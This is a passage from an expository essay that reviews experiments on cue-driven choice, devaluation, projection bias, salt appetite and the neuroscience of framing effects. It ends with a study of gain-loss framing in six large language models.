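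The effect was smaller in that group, at about 18 percentage points compared with 25. The estimated difference was 7 points, but the data were compatible with anything from almost zero to 14. Cartoni and colleagues suggest that the students became less certain of winning during the test, when a grey square covered the place where the snacks had appeared, even though the experimenters had told them to assume they were still winning. The two groups also differed in how often they had won during training, with an average of 279 times for students whose presses were always rewarded and 81 for the others. The result gives the belief explanation some support, but most of the effect didn't depend on how often presses had been rewarded.

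Experiments with instructions test this more directly. In a 2014 study, Lee Hogarth and colleagues told participants that a drug-related cue didn't mean the matching action was more likely to be rewarded, and the cue's effect disappeared. Eder and colleagues also cite experiments in which instructions reversed the effect, so that cues favoured the opposite action, but only when people had enough spare mental capacity. Priming alone doesn't easily explain this reversal, because the idea of a reward should trigger the same action whatever the instructions are.

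Another way to change people's expectations is to stop the reward from following the cue. González, Garre-Frutos and colleagues (2025), in *Extinction of outcome-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer*, did this with a virtual vending machine. Participants learned to tilt it one way for one snack and the other way for another. They also learned which snack to expect when the machine lit up in a particular colour. Later, the machine was empty when it lit up in some of those colours.

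In the test, 56 participants saw two machines at once. One machine's colour still predicted a snack, while the other's used to predict the other snack but now meant the machine was empty. In six seconds, participants tilted the machines an average of 16.3 times in the direction for the snack that was still available and 10.3 times in the other direction. If both colours had kept their original effect, they would have cancelled each other out. The difference in tilts was larger among participants who knew more about what the colours now meant.

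This result fits the belief explanation, but the experimenters had told participants that the colours showed which snack was likely to fall. People who use a colour as information after hearing this may respond differently to a cue that nobody has explained. In Hogarth's study, showing the cue repeatedly without a reward didn't weaken its effect.

The attention explanation has been tested less directly. People looked less at lager pictures after the bitter drink, and this difference statistically accounted for the lower rate of alcohol choices when a lager picture was on the screen. But people may look at a drink more because they want it, so the correlation doesn't show that attention caused the choices. González and colleagues also measured how much colours linked to high rewards distracted people in a visual search task, and found no clear relationship between this distraction and the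 strength of transfer.

### A currency that becomes worthless

Eder and colleagues removed a reward's value more completely than a bitter sip of lager does. Their 41 participants played stockbrokers who pressed three buttons to earn three invented currencies. They also learned which currency each of three companies traded in. A fourth company made no trades and served as a neutral cue. At first, 50 units of any currency were worth one euro.

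In the first transfer test, participants pressed the button for a company's currency more often when they saw that company's symbol, even though the experimenters had told them that the companies' trades didn't affect participants' profits. This is some evidence against the belief explanation, although participants may still have suspected that the symbols were useful. They also lost no money by following a symbol, because all three buttons paid equally well.

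The experimenters then announced a financial crisis that made one currency worthless. While the neutral symbol was showing, participants pressed for this currency an average of 1.1 times in eight seconds, down from 9.7. The effect of the matching company's symbol clearly shrank and was no longer detectable, though the data don't rule out a small remaining effect. The effects of the other two symbols stayed about the same.

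This could mean that the symbol no longer primed the action, or that participants felt the urge to press and suppressed it. Eder and colleagues scanned participants' brains to test for suppression. Before collecting the data, they predicted that the symbol for the worthless currency would increase activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region that some researchers think determines when controlling a response is worth the effort. Instead, activity there was lower than with the neutral symbol.

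The scans therefore showed no sign of an effortful struggle against a habit. But the change came largely from higher activity during the neutral symbol, whose meaning had stayed the same. Eder and colleagues have no firm explanation for this and acknowledge that participants may have stopped pressing without needing cognitive control. Participants' button pressing is more informative here than the brain scans.

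An earlier experiment by Eder and David Dignath may help explain why the cue lost its effect here but not in the alcohol study. They made lemonade taste bad and then tested whether a lemonade cue still increased the matching action. The cue had no such effect when participants had to drink the lemonade immediately after the test, but it did when they could drink it later. The worthless currency would be worthless at any time, whereas the drinkers in the alcohol study were supposedly earning normal drinks to take home.

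Incomplete devaluation is a less convincing explanation of the result in rats with taste aversions, because those rats also ate less of the food and worked less for it. Priming is still the best explanation of that result. People, however, can reason about what a cue means and what a reward is worth, and this reasoning may often override any priming.

### When the method fails to remove the value

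The same difficulty affects research on human habits. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who had trained for three days kept pressing a key for a food after eating their fill of it, while people who had trained for one day pressed less. Three later studies did not find this effect of extra training. In two of them, most participants in both groups barely adjusted their behaviour, and the researchers suggested that people had formed habits within a single day.

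Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that many of these people still wanted the food. They might have planned to eat it later, or thought that earning more would count as doing well in the experiment. Others may have pressed out of boredom. On average, participants rated the food as less pleasant after eating it, but an average can fall even if some people's ratings hardly change.

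To avoid these problems, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues tested 107 students with money as the reward, and devalued one outcome by making it cause a loss instead of a gain. They found no effect of extra training. They had expected all the students to form one goal-directed group, but two groups described the data best. Even so, most students behaved in a goal-directed way, and apparent habits were more common among those for whom the devaluation had worked less well. In analyses they hadn't planned, they also linked apparent habits to misunderstanding the instructions, and to weak devaluation in the data from the two earlier studies.

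Mistaken beliefs can also look like habits. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) kept the reward's value the same but changed whether acting to get it was worthwhile. In training, pressing a key in a given second produced coins 60 per cent of the time, and not pressing produced none. In the test, pressing still produced coins 60 per cent of the time, but not pressing produced them 90 per cent of the time. Someone who kept pressing out of habit would earn fewer coins than someone who stopped.

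In the first of three experiments, 50 participants practised responding to one shape for 24 two-minute blocks and to another for six. By the end of training, they pressed in about 90 per cent of seconds for both shapes. In the test, this fell to 38 per cent for the more practised shape and 36 per cent for the other. Two further experiments, with 57 and 147 participants, also found no clear effect of extra practice.

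Some people kept pressing in the test, and in all three experiments they tended to be the ones who still believed that pressing produced coins. Pressing was a sensible way to pursue money for someone who hadn't noticed the change, even though it looked like a habit.

### What this means for drives

An action or cue effect that persists after the reward is devalued is poor evidence of a separate drive. If the devaluation was incomplete, the person may still be pursuing the reward for ordinary reasons. If it was complete, the result counts against a drive for that reward, because such a drive should lose its influence once the reward no longer has any value to the person. Priming is then the more natural explanation, or habit if the action is well practised.

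One version of the drive reading avoids this conclusion. Some researchers think that cues for a reward can trigger "wanting" even when the person no longer gets anything good from it. This could explain why a lager picture makes people choose lager after a bitter sip, but so could priming. An experimenter could separate the two by making the reward worthless and then offering a new way to get it that the person understands but has never practised. Priming should mainly favour the practised action, whereas wanting the reward should also make people try the new one.

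If a cue stops working when the reward loses its value, it could have worked through a drive or a belief. The stockbrokers may have ignored the symbol of the worthless currency because they no longer wanted that currency, or because it no longer mattered whether the symbol made a payment more likely. Attention could also explain the result, since they had nothing to gain by attending to the symbol.

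General transfer in rats is better evidence for a drive, because the cue increases several actions and loses this effect when the animal has eaten enough. General transfer may be harder to find in people. In another experiment by González and colleagues, with 58 participants, a colour that predicted a third snack didn't increase tilting above its usual rate. General transfer also doesn't explain why a rat would switch from one food to another, since a cue for one food makes the rat work harder for others as well.

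## Hunger, arousal and other bodily states

A meal can make a food less rewarding, so experimenters use meals for devaluation. Meals also change everyday choices. Someone who picks an apple straight after lunch may want a chocolate bar at five o'clock. Hunger seems an obvious example of a context that strengthens a drive, but economists can also describe this person with one fixed set of values, in which chocolate is worth more to them when they are hungry.

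### Hot and cold states

George Loewenstein, a professor of economics and psychology at Carnegie Mellon University, groups hunger with thirst, pain, craving and sexual arousal as "visceral" states. In *Out of Control* (1996), he uses them to explain why people often knowingly act against their own interest. A person is "hot" when in such a state and "cold" otherwise.

People in one bodily state tend to underestimate how different their wishes will be in another, which Loewenstein calls a hot-cold empathy gap. After a huge dinner, people say they will skip breakfast, then eat it as usual the next morning. Hungry diners make the opposite mistake and order more than they can finish. In Social Science Space's *George Loewenstein on hot and cold affect* (2022), Loewenstein says that people keep making these mistakes however often their state changes.

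People also misjudge how bodily states affected past behaviour. In the *Visceral Drives in Retrospect* experiments, tired people attributed past behaviour mainly to states such as tiredness, while rested people underestimated these influences, even on their own behaviour. Asking people afterwards which drive moved them is therefore unreliable.

### Snacks chosen a week ahead

A chocolate bar eaten now benefits a hungry person more than someone who is full, so it is debatable whether the two face the same options. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, avoided this problem by asking people to choose in advance. They offered free snacks to 200 employees in Amsterdam, who didn't know they were in an experiment. The employees chose between fruit and less healthy snacks (crisps, nuts or chocolate bars) for delivery a week later. Some chose just after lunch and others late in the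 afternoon, and all knew at which of these times their snack would arrive. When it did, the experimenters let them choose again.

Each of the four groups had 50 people. The table shows the percentage who chose an unhealthy snack. The last column is calculated from the numbers who changed their minds.

| When choosing | At delivery | Choice a week ahead | Choice on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
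| Full | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Full | 42% | 82% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 70% |

(Going by the counts in the original paper, the two middle figures for advance choices should be 54 and 44.)

People allowed for their future hunger, but their present hunger also affected their choices. It raised the share of unhealthy choices by 22 percentage points when they expected to be hungry at delivery and by 16 points when they expected to be full. Neither increase changed which option most people chose. "Hungry" here only means that it was late afternoon, when people may also be tired or bored.

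The biggest reversal in this experiment occurred among people who were full both times, of whom 74 per cent chose fruit in advance and 70 per cent chose an unhealthy snack on the day. This can't be an empathy gap, because they only had to consult their current appetite to know what they would want. Read and van Leeuwen explain it by the extra weight that people give to immediate pleasure. This single fixed rule produces the reversal without a second drive. In their example, a healthy option gives 25 units of benefit at first and 200 later, an unhealthy one gives 100 each time, and anything that isn't immediate counts for half. On the day, the unhealthy option wins by 150 to 125. If both options are still one period away, all their benefits are halved, and the healthy option wins by 112.5 to 100.

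### A model of projection bias

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, turn the empathy gap into a formula. Let *u*(*c*, *s*) be the value that someone gets from consuming *c* in state *s*. A person who is now in state *s′* and has to predict this value expects

$$\tilde u(c, s \mid s') = (1-\alpha)\,u(c, s) + \alpha\,u(c, s')$$

The prediction is a weighted average of the value in the future state and the value in the present one, where α is the weight on the present. If α is 0, the person predicts correctly, and if α is 1, they expect to want exactly what they want now.

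Suppose a chocolate bar is worth 10 to someone when they are hungry and 3 when they are full, while an apple is worth 6 and 5. They have to order a snack for a time when they will be full, and their α is 0.4. If they order while hungry, they expect the bar to be worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.8 and the apple 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 6 = 5.4, so they order the bar. If they order while full, they correctly expect 3 and 5, so they order the apple. This is a preference reversal in the strict sense, because the choice is between the same snacks, delivered at the same time, and the person will be equally full when they arrive.

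The Amsterdam data suggest an α of roughly 0.4. Loewenstein and colleagues assume that advance choices showed true preferences in the two groups whose hunger was the same both times. On that assumption, and if the percentages could stand in for utilities, α would be about 0.4 for one of the other groups and 0.3 for the other. But many people in all four groups changed their minds on the day, so it is questionable whether any of the advance choices showed what they really wanted.

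### Wanting more and predicting badly

In the formula, someone with an α of 0 still wants the bar when hungry and the apple when full. Their utility function doesn't change, because hunger is one of its inputs. They can reverse their choice every afternoon without making a mistake or having any conflict between goals.

Projection bias is an additional error, and it fits the belief reading because the person wants to enjoy next week's snack but is wrong about which one they will enjoy. Loewenstein and colleagues note that the model works much the same whether people misjudge how hungry they will be or how hunger will change their tastes.

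However, the snack experiment doesn't prove that people held such a mistaken belief. An office worker might know that they will be full next Thursday and still ask for a Mars bar because they want one now. Their present hunger would then be affecting the choice directly, as the drive reading has it. Choices alone can't show which explanation is right, for much the same reason that the wife's insurance decision couldn't show what she believed. An experimenter could pay people for accurate predictions of what they will want, and then let them choose. If hungry people predicted that they would want fruit but ordered chocolate anyway, a mistaken belief would be a poor explanation.

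Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment on ownership in which researchers paid participants for accurate predictions. People who had been given a coffee mug asked an average of $6.37 for it, while people without one offered $1.85. The owners guessed that buyers would offer $3.93, and the buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39. Both guesses correspond to an α of about 0.45. So people make this kind of mistake even when they are paid to be accurate, though owning a mug isn't a bodily state and the participants were predicting other people's prices.

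### Thirst

Leaf Van Boven and Loewenstein found a similar error with thirst in 2003. They asked people, either before or after vigorous exercise, to imagine hikers lost without food or water. Those who had just exercised mentioned the hikers' thirst more often and expected it to trouble them more. They didn't mention hunger more often, so exercise hadn't made every kind of discomfort more prominent. A drive for water can't easily explain this directly, because believing that an imaginary hiker is thirsty doesn't help anyone get water.

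*Projection of visceral needs* (Ahn, Oettingen and Gollwitzer, 2017) replicated and extended this work, finding that people projected their thirst onto others more when it was strong and they hadn't been able to quench it.

An apparent effect of eating pretzels on people's plans for themselves disappeared in a better-controlled experiment. In the earlier experiment, 33 adults ate pretzels and then said whether they would like pretzels or water the next day. Only 21 per cent chose pretzels, compared with 66 per cent of 32 adults who answered after a lecture without eating any. But the researchers hadn't assigned people to the two groups at random, and the settings were different. Mazachowsky, McKenzie and colleagues (2021) corrected both problems in a study of 198 students, *"These pretzels are making me thirsty" so I'll have water tomorrow*. Of those who had eaten pretzels, 20 per cent chose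 them for the next day, compared with 21 per cent of those who hadn't. The order of the options had a larger effect, with 86 per cent choosing water when the experimenter mentioned it first and 73.5 per cent when it came second.

Across both groups, thirstier students were more likely to choose water. Mazachowsky and colleagues count this as a partial replication, but it is weak evidence of projection because some people may be thirsty most days and correctly expect to be thirsty tomorrow.

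### Sexual arousal

In *The Heat of the Moment*, Ariely and Loewenstein (2006) studied 35 male students at Berkeley, 24 of whom answered the same questions both when aroused and when not. The students used a laptop at home and answered on a scale from 0 ("no") to 100 ("yes"). The table shows some of the average answers.

| Question | Not aroused | Aroused |
|---|---|---|
| Would you always use a condom with a new partner whose sexual history you didn't know? | 88 | 69 |
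| Would you tell a woman you loved her to improve your chances of sex? | 30 | 51 |
| Would you keep trying to have sex after your date said no? | 20 | 45 |
| Can a woman get pregnant if the man withdraws before ejaculating? | 92 | 92 |
| Can a good friend give you a sexually transmitted disease? | 86 | 89 |

Arousal hardly affected the men's answers to the two factual questions, so they don't seem to have forgotten the risks. This makes a simple belief explanation less likely, although Ariely and Loewenstein cite other research in which sexual motivation distorted people's estimates of the risk of infection. Arousal also made 16 of 20 sexual stimuli and activities significantly more appealing. A drive should produce such a broad change towards one kind of outcome. But Ariely and Loewenstein also compare arousal to tunnel vision, in which people lose sight of other goals, which is closer to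 the attention explanation.

The men predicted their behavior, and nobody observed it. Arousal may have made them more candid, though the effect was about as large for embarrassing questions as for others. The evidence for an empathy gap also depends on the aroused answers being closer to how the men would really behave. Ariely and Loewenstein think they were, but acknowledge that they couldn't check. Twelve of the men answered in a neutral state both before and after the aroused session. Their two sets of neutral answers were indistinguishable, so if the aroused answers were accurate, the men had learned nothing from giving them.

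Later studies found weaker effects. *Love on the Brain*, a thesis from Wellington, reports that arousal affected sexual decisions, but less than in Ariely and Loewenstein's 2006 study. Its physical measures of arousal also did not match what participants reported, which is a concern because the 2006 study relied on self-reports. In *Arousal and Economic Decision Making* (2016), arousing images had a negligible effect on impatience, snack choice and risk-taking with losses, but modestly increased risk-taking with gains. These effects were smaller and less consistent than those of a mental load like the one in the cake and fruit salad experiment. So arousal from pictures doesn't seem to loosen self-control in general.

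### Projection bias in the shops

Feeling cold can affect what people buy. Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, analysed orders for cold-weather items. They estimate that customers are 3.95 per cent more likely to return an item if the temperature is 30°F lower on the day they order it. This suggests that some of the buyers overestimated how much they would want the item later. Higher sales on cold days would not be enough to show this, because people might just need coats then.

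Explanations other than projection bias are possible. Buchheim and Kolaska, who studied advance ticket sales for an outdoor cinema, point out that customers may expect the current weather to last, or that the weather may make some options or future events more salient. In *Daily Temperature and Sales of Energy-using Durables* (2024), Bonan, Cattaneo and colleagues analyzed an online retailer's records. On hot days, customers bought more air conditioners, chose less efficient ones and searched less before buying, while sales of appliances whose usefulness doesn't depend on the weather stayed the same. The researchers conclude that memory and attention can explain this. Projection bias explains the extra sales, but less obviously the choice of less efficient machines.

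### What is left for the drive reading

Bodily needs fit the definition of a drive better than anything in the experiments on wording or decoys. Hunger and thirst last until something satisfies them, and they can guide many different actions. In the three studies in *The Valjean effect* (2016), hungry or thirsty people were more likely than others to cheat to win a prize, but only if the prize would relieve their need, such as a bottle of water for a thirsty person. A general loss of self-control would have increased cheating for unrelated prizes too.

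Even so, a single utility function with thirst as an input makes the same prediction, since water is worth more to a thirsty person. For choices about the present, the two descriptions differ mainly in vocabulary. They make different predictions about choices for the future, because someone with one utility function and accurate beliefs would order the same snack for next Thursday whether or not they were hungry now.

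### A salt cue that became attractive at once

Researchers studying hunger can't easily tell how much of a food's appeal comes from past meals. Salt avoids this problem because laboratory rats' normal diet almost never leaves them short of sodium. Researchers can teach rats that a cue signals unpleasantly salty water, then use drugs or a special diet to deplete their sodium for the first time. In 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge reported that such a cue became attractive immediately, before the rats had ever tasted the salt as pleasant.

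*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes the same change from negative to positive for sounds, sights and tastes that rats had learned to associate with salt. According to *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, sodium-depleted rats also perform actions associated with salt more often, even if they have never been depleted before and have had no chance to relearn salt's value.

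A rat that had stored only a single value for the cue couldn't do this. If the cue had a value of −5 after training, it would keep that value until the rat tasted salt again and found it pleasant. The rat must have learned something about what the cue signals, and its bodily state must determine what that is worth now. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* recounts Frederick Toates's proposal from the 1980s that a learned cue's power to motivate depends on the animal's current internal state, just as the pleasure of food does.

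The rats had received no new information about the cue, so a change in what they expected to follow it probably doesn't explain the result. Attention could explain it only if low sodium shifted the rats' attention from the nasty taste of salt to its benefits, and attention that follows a bodily need in this way is hard to distinguish from a drive.

A single goal can still produce such a reversal. Suppose a rat wants only to keep its sodium at 100 units, and a salty drink adds 10. The drink takes the rat 10 units further from its goal if its sodium is at 100, but 10 units closer if it is at 80. In the simulations in *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation*, an agent that learned from rewards based on changes in this distance both approached and avoided salt. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* uses a similar agent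 to model how the taste of salt and the need for it interact.

The salt experiment is harder to explain with shard theory than with a single goal. These rats had never been short of sodium, so past reinforcement in that state can't have built a shard for salt. The rats may have learned the link between cue and salt, but the new value of salt came from their inherited physiology. The inborn reward circuitry in Pope and Turner's account doesn't explain the result either, because the cue became attractive before salt had rewarded any behavior.

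It is unclear how far this extends to other needs. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* describes salt as the only food known to be either punishing or rewarding depending on the body's state. People who crave chocolate have usually eaten it many times while hungry, so their craving could come from inherited physiology, past reinforcement or both.

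## Brain imaging of the framing effect

Researchers can rarely tell from choices alone whether a drive or a fixed set of values produced them, so some have looked for competing processes in the brain. In 2006, Benedetto De Martino and three colleagues at University College London scanned 20 students and graduates while they made choices worded in terms of gains or losses. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity.

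Participants saw a starting sum, such as £50, and then chose between a sure amount and a gamble. The gain frame described the sure amount as "keep £20" and the loss frame described it as "lose £30". The gamble was shown as a pie chart that looked the same in both frames. In this example, it would give a 40 per cent chance of keeping the whole £50 and a 60 per cent chance of losing it all, so the two options were worth the same on average. Participants never saw the results of their choices, so they couldn't learn during the experiment to associate either wording with a better deal.

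The 20 participants gambled 42.9 per cent of the time in the gain frame and 61.6 per cent in the loss frame. Both figures differed reliably from 50 per cent, so the group reversed its preference. Each participant saw both frames, unlike in the disease problem, and all of them gambled more in the loss frame, though some only slightly. When asked afterwards, 16 of them seemed unaware of any bias.

### The case for an emotional system

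De Martino and colleagues compared choices that followed the frame (the sure amount in the gain frame, the gamble in the loss frame) with choices that went against it. Each group contains both frames and both options, so a difference in brain activity between them can't come simply from gambling or from reading the word "lose".

The amygdala, a small region on each side of the brain often linked with fear, was more active when people followed the frame, and this held in each frame separately. The anterior cingulate cortex, where Eder and colleagues looked for signs of effortful control, was more active when people chose against the frame. People who were less affected by the frames also showed more activity in the orbital and medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead and above the eyes. The correlations were about 0.8, which is probably too high, because the researchers searched many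 points in the brain and reported the strongest correlations. Amygdala activity didn't predict how strongly the frames affected a person.

De Martino and colleagues concluded that the framing effect results from an "affect heuristic", a shortcut that relies on feelings and is supported by an emotional system. They took the cingulate activity as a sign of conflict between this system and more analytic tendencies. They suggested that people who resist frames may represent their own emotional biases better and so be able to correct for them.

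This is close to the drive reading, but the amygdala result doesn't show what the drive would be for. The amygdala was more active when people took the sure amount in one frame and when they gambled in the other. A drive to avoid losses could be behind both choices. The activity could also be a signal that marks whichever option the person likes better at that moment, which would appear under any of the three readings.

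### A larger study and a different explanation

Li, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Reason's Enemy Is Not Emotion*, repeated the experiment with many more people. They analysed 143 participants, who each made 126 choices with starting sums between 8 and 42 dollars. Participants behaved much as before, gambling on 37 per cent of gain trials and 55 per cent of loss trials. The study also replicated the main brain results, with the amygdala more active when people followed the frame and the anterior cingulate more active when they didn't.

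But many other regions were more active when people followed the frame, including some in the "default mode network", which is most active when people are not engaged in a task. Li and colleagues therefore compared the pattern of activity across the whole brain with maps from Neurosynth, a database that then covered more than 8,000 imaging studies. Neurosynth has a map of the brain activity associated with each of 2,592 terms, such as "fear" or "working memory".

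The pattern for following the frame matched the maps for terms such as "resting" and "default" better than those for emotion. It correlated at 0.14 with the "fear" map, 0.17 with "anger" and 0.16 with "happy". The opposite pattern, for choosing against the frame, best matched maps for effortful work, such as "executive" and "load". People were more likely to follow the frame on trials when their brain activity looked more like the resting maps, even after Li and colleagues controlled for how long each choice took. Similarity to the emotion maps didn't predict whether people followed the frame.

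Li and colleagues conclude that people follow the frame when they put little effort into the choice. This explanation doesn't require an opposing emotional drive. Suppose someone's only goal is to get as much money as possible. On four trials in five they work out that the two options are worth the same, and gamble half the time. On the fifth they make no effort, so they take the sure option if it is labelled "keep" and refuse it if it is labelled "lose". They will gamble 40 per cent of the time in the gain frame and 60 per cent in the loss frame, which is nearly what De Martino and colleagues observed.

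The explanation is plausible, but the trial-by-trial test gave the resting maps an advantage. Li and colleagues chose those maps because they best matched the difference between the two types of choice in the same participants, but chose the emotion maps by topic. They also had to leave out 61 people who hadn't made enough choices of each type, so the result may not apply to people who almost always follow the frame.

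Response times are ambiguous too. Choices against the frame took 1.92 seconds on average, compared with 1.75 for choices that followed it. The difference may reflect extra effort, or it may arise because people are most likely to go against their usual tendency when they find the options nearly equal, and such choices take longer anyway.

Low effort also explains when people follow the frame, but it explains less well why the word "lose" puts them off. They may have learned that things described as losses usually turn out worse, in which case the shortcut is a rough belief. Or they may have a mild aversion to losses that shows only when they aren't concentrating. The scans don't distinguish between the two.

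### What activity in a region can establish

Concluding from amygdala activity that people felt an emotion is an example of reverse inference, in which researchers infer a mental process from activity in a brain region. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, points out that this would be logically valid only if the region were active when, and only when, the process took place. Otherwise activity is evidence whose strength depends on how selective the region is. If *E* means that the process occurred and *A* that the region was active, Bayes' theorem gives

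$$P(E \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid E)\,P(E)}{P(A \mid E)\,P(E) + P(A \mid \text{not } E)\,P(\text{not } E)}$$

Suppose the amygdala is active in 60 per cent of tasks that provoke emotion. The table shows how likely an emotion is when researchers see amygdala activity, depending on how likely they thought the emotion was beforehand and how often the amygdala is active without any emotion.

| Chance of emotion beforehand | Amygdala active without emotion | Chance of emotion afterwards |
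|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 67% |
| 50% | 5% | 92% |
| 20% | 30% | 33% |
| 20% | 5% | 75% |

Poldrack estimated these rates for Broca's area, which textbooks associate with language, using a database of imaging results. A cube 20 mm wide in this area was active in 19 per cent of comparisons that involved language and 8 per cent of those that didn't. For someone who starts out undecided, activity there raises the chance that a task involves language from 50 to 69 per cent. This is rather weak evidence, even for a region so firmly linked to language.

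Activity in the anterior cingulate is similarly hard to interpret. *Neural evidence for description dependent reward processing in the framing effect* argues that, besides inhibiting the amygdala, this region may help to evaluate how much an outcome matters. More activity there therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a person is suppressing an emotion.

Li and colleagues also rely on reverse inference, but more carefully. They used patterns across the whole brain, which Poldrack thought might be more selective than single regions. But the default mode network is also active when people think about others. Li and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their findings, because participants played half the trials for a charity and the results were the same as when they played for themselves.

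Even if researchers could be certain that people felt an emotion, that alone would not show that they had a separate drive. Someone with a single set of values can feel uneasy about losing money. If the unease is just as likely with one set of values as with two competing drives, detecting it doesn't favor either explanation.

### Later scans and skin responses

Later imaging results are mixed. *Domain-specific neural substrates underlie the framing effect* (Sun, Hu and Yu, 2022) found the amygdala pattern again when participants started from a gain. When they started from a loss, the frames affected their choices about as much, but the pattern appeared in the striatum, which researchers often link with reward. *Neurobiological Correlates of Decision-Making in Framing Conditions* (Grashoff, Hofmann and colleagues), a lesser piece of evidence from a student journal, reports the cingulate result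 but not the amygdala one. Kühberger concludes in his review that it is not yet clear from neuroscience which processes cause framing effects, and cites a 2017 study that found no direct role for the amygdala.

The wording of a risk seems to affect the body's response to it. Ring (2015), in *The framing effect and skin conductance responses*, told 40 students either their chance of getting an unpleasant electric shock or their chance of not getting one. While they waited, their skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal, was higher if they had been told the chance of getting a shock. The size of this difference didn't clearly depend on whether that chance was 20, 50 or 80 per cent. Ring had checked that the students could work out the odds from both wordings, so misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation. But the students made no choices, and Ring acknowledges that the experiment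 can't show whether arousal affects decisions.

### Damage to the amygdala

If the amygdala causes the framing effect, people without a working amygdala shouldn't show it. In *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion*, Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues (2010) tested 34-year-old twins with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare inherited condition that had destroyed the amygdala on both sides. The twins gambled 15 and 18 percentage points more often in the loss frame than in the gain frame, compared with an average difference of 23 points among 20 healthy women.

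Li and colleagues cite this as evidence that the framing effect doesn't depend on the amygdala. It counts against a simple causal role for the amygdala, but less strongly than it seems. The healthy women varied so much that even a patient with no framing effect would have been within one standard deviation of their average. Each twin made 32 choices per frame, so her effect amounts to five or six extra gambles, and either twin's result alone could be chance. But both twins showed the effect, and Talmi and colleagues report the same pattern when they include two further sessions.

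The twins had probably lacked a working amygdala since early life, so other regions may have taken over its role. Talmi and colleagues also suggest that the amygdala may signal the value people place on the option the frame favours, without causing them to choose it.

They see a resemblance between framing and Pavlovian-instrumental transfer, which also involves the amygdala. On this view, "keep" and "lose" are cues that people learned long before the experiment. *Conditioned associations and economic decision biases* supports the comparison, since the left amygdala was active when participants' gambling was biased by cues they had learned to associate with winning or losing. But as in the transfer experiments, such cues could work through beliefs or priming instead of drives.

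### Evidence that would point to separate drives

The best evidence would come from changing the brain and finding that only one side of the reversal disappears. Suppose the word "keep" activates a drive to secure gains, "lose" activates a drive to avoid losses, and people would gamble 52 per cent of the time if the wording had no effect. Different changes to the brain would then have different results, which can be illustrated with hypothetical figures based on the 2006 experiment.

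| Effect of the damage or stimulation | Gambles in gain frame | Gambles in loss frame |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 62% |
| Removes the drive to avoid losses | 43% | 52% |
| Removes the drive to secure gains | 52% | 62% |
| Makes people put in more effort | 52% | 52% |
| Makes people keener on risk in general | 53% | 72% |

The twins come closest to the last row. Both gambled more than the healthy women in both frames, although these differences weren't statistically significant.

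Talmi and colleagues describe another study with a more promising pattern, in which patients with damage around the amygdala gambled more than healthy people when choosing between gains, but about as much when choosing between losses. However, that study didn't test different descriptions of the same outcomes, and the damage extended well beyond the amygdala. *Fear and anger have opposite effects on risk seeking in the gain frame* reports an experiment on people without brain damage. Those who had been made angry gambled more in the gain frame, and the influence of emotion depended on the frame.

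One advantage of stimulation is that researchers can use it on healthy adults. In *Noninvasive stimulation of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex modulates rationality of human decision-making*, researchers targeted part of the medial prefrontal cortex with a weak current through the scalp. The framing effect was smaller after excitatory stimulation than after inhibitory stimulation, mainly, according to the study, because people became less biased against losses and risks. This is evidence that the region affects framing, but it doesn't show whether excitatory stimulation weakened the effect or inhibitory stimulation strengthened it. A smaller effect could also mean that people thought harder. In a later experiment, *Self-referencing versus other-referencing in gambling*, the difference in brain activity between frames was again smaller after excitatory stimulation, but it correlated only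 weakly (0.22) with the difference in how pleasant people rated the two frames.

A one-sided change still wouldn't be conclusive, because someone who no longer reacts to "lose" may have stopped noticing the word, or may have a single value scale on which losses now count for less. Finding the opposite pattern too, where damage elsewhere removes the response to gains but leaves the response to losses intact, would help. Researchers could then test the patients on something unrelated. People who have lost a drive to avoid losses should spend less on insurance and look less hard for a missing wallet, even though they can still say how much money was in it.

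## Gain and loss wording in language models

Researchers can put the same question to a language model hundreds of times in separate conversations. Earlier answers don't carry over, so the same model can be tested in both frames, whereas each student in the original disease problem saw only one. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) collected 11,519 choices from six models this way in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*. Without further information about the options, every model chose the safe option much more often when the wording described gains than when it described losses.

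### Six models and seven information cards

The models chose between a safe option and a gamble in four scenarios. An outbreak threatened 600 people, a reserve fund could lose 600,000 dollars, a storm threatened 600 units of equipment, and a wildfire threatened 600 hectares of forest. The safe option always saved a third of what was at risk, and the gamble saved everything or nothing. The gamble's chance of success was one in three in the outbreak and the storm, and between 10 and 50 per cent in the other two.

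Each scenario also had a mirrored version with the same facts in the opposite frame. In the storm scenario, for example, the safe option meant either that 400 units would be lost or that 200 would be saved. Without mirrored versions, a difference between frames could mean that models take fewer risks with people than with equipment. Chandramouli and Gernand also put the two options in random order, so a habit of picking the first option couldn't produce the effect.

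In some runs, the model received only the scenario. In others, it could first open some of seven cards about matters such as cost, timing and the worst case, with a limit of two, three or four cards. The gap in the table is the percentage of safe choices under gain wording minus the percentage under loss wording.

| Model | Safe choices without cards (gain, loss) | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
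|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100%, 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100%, 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98%, 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97%, 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
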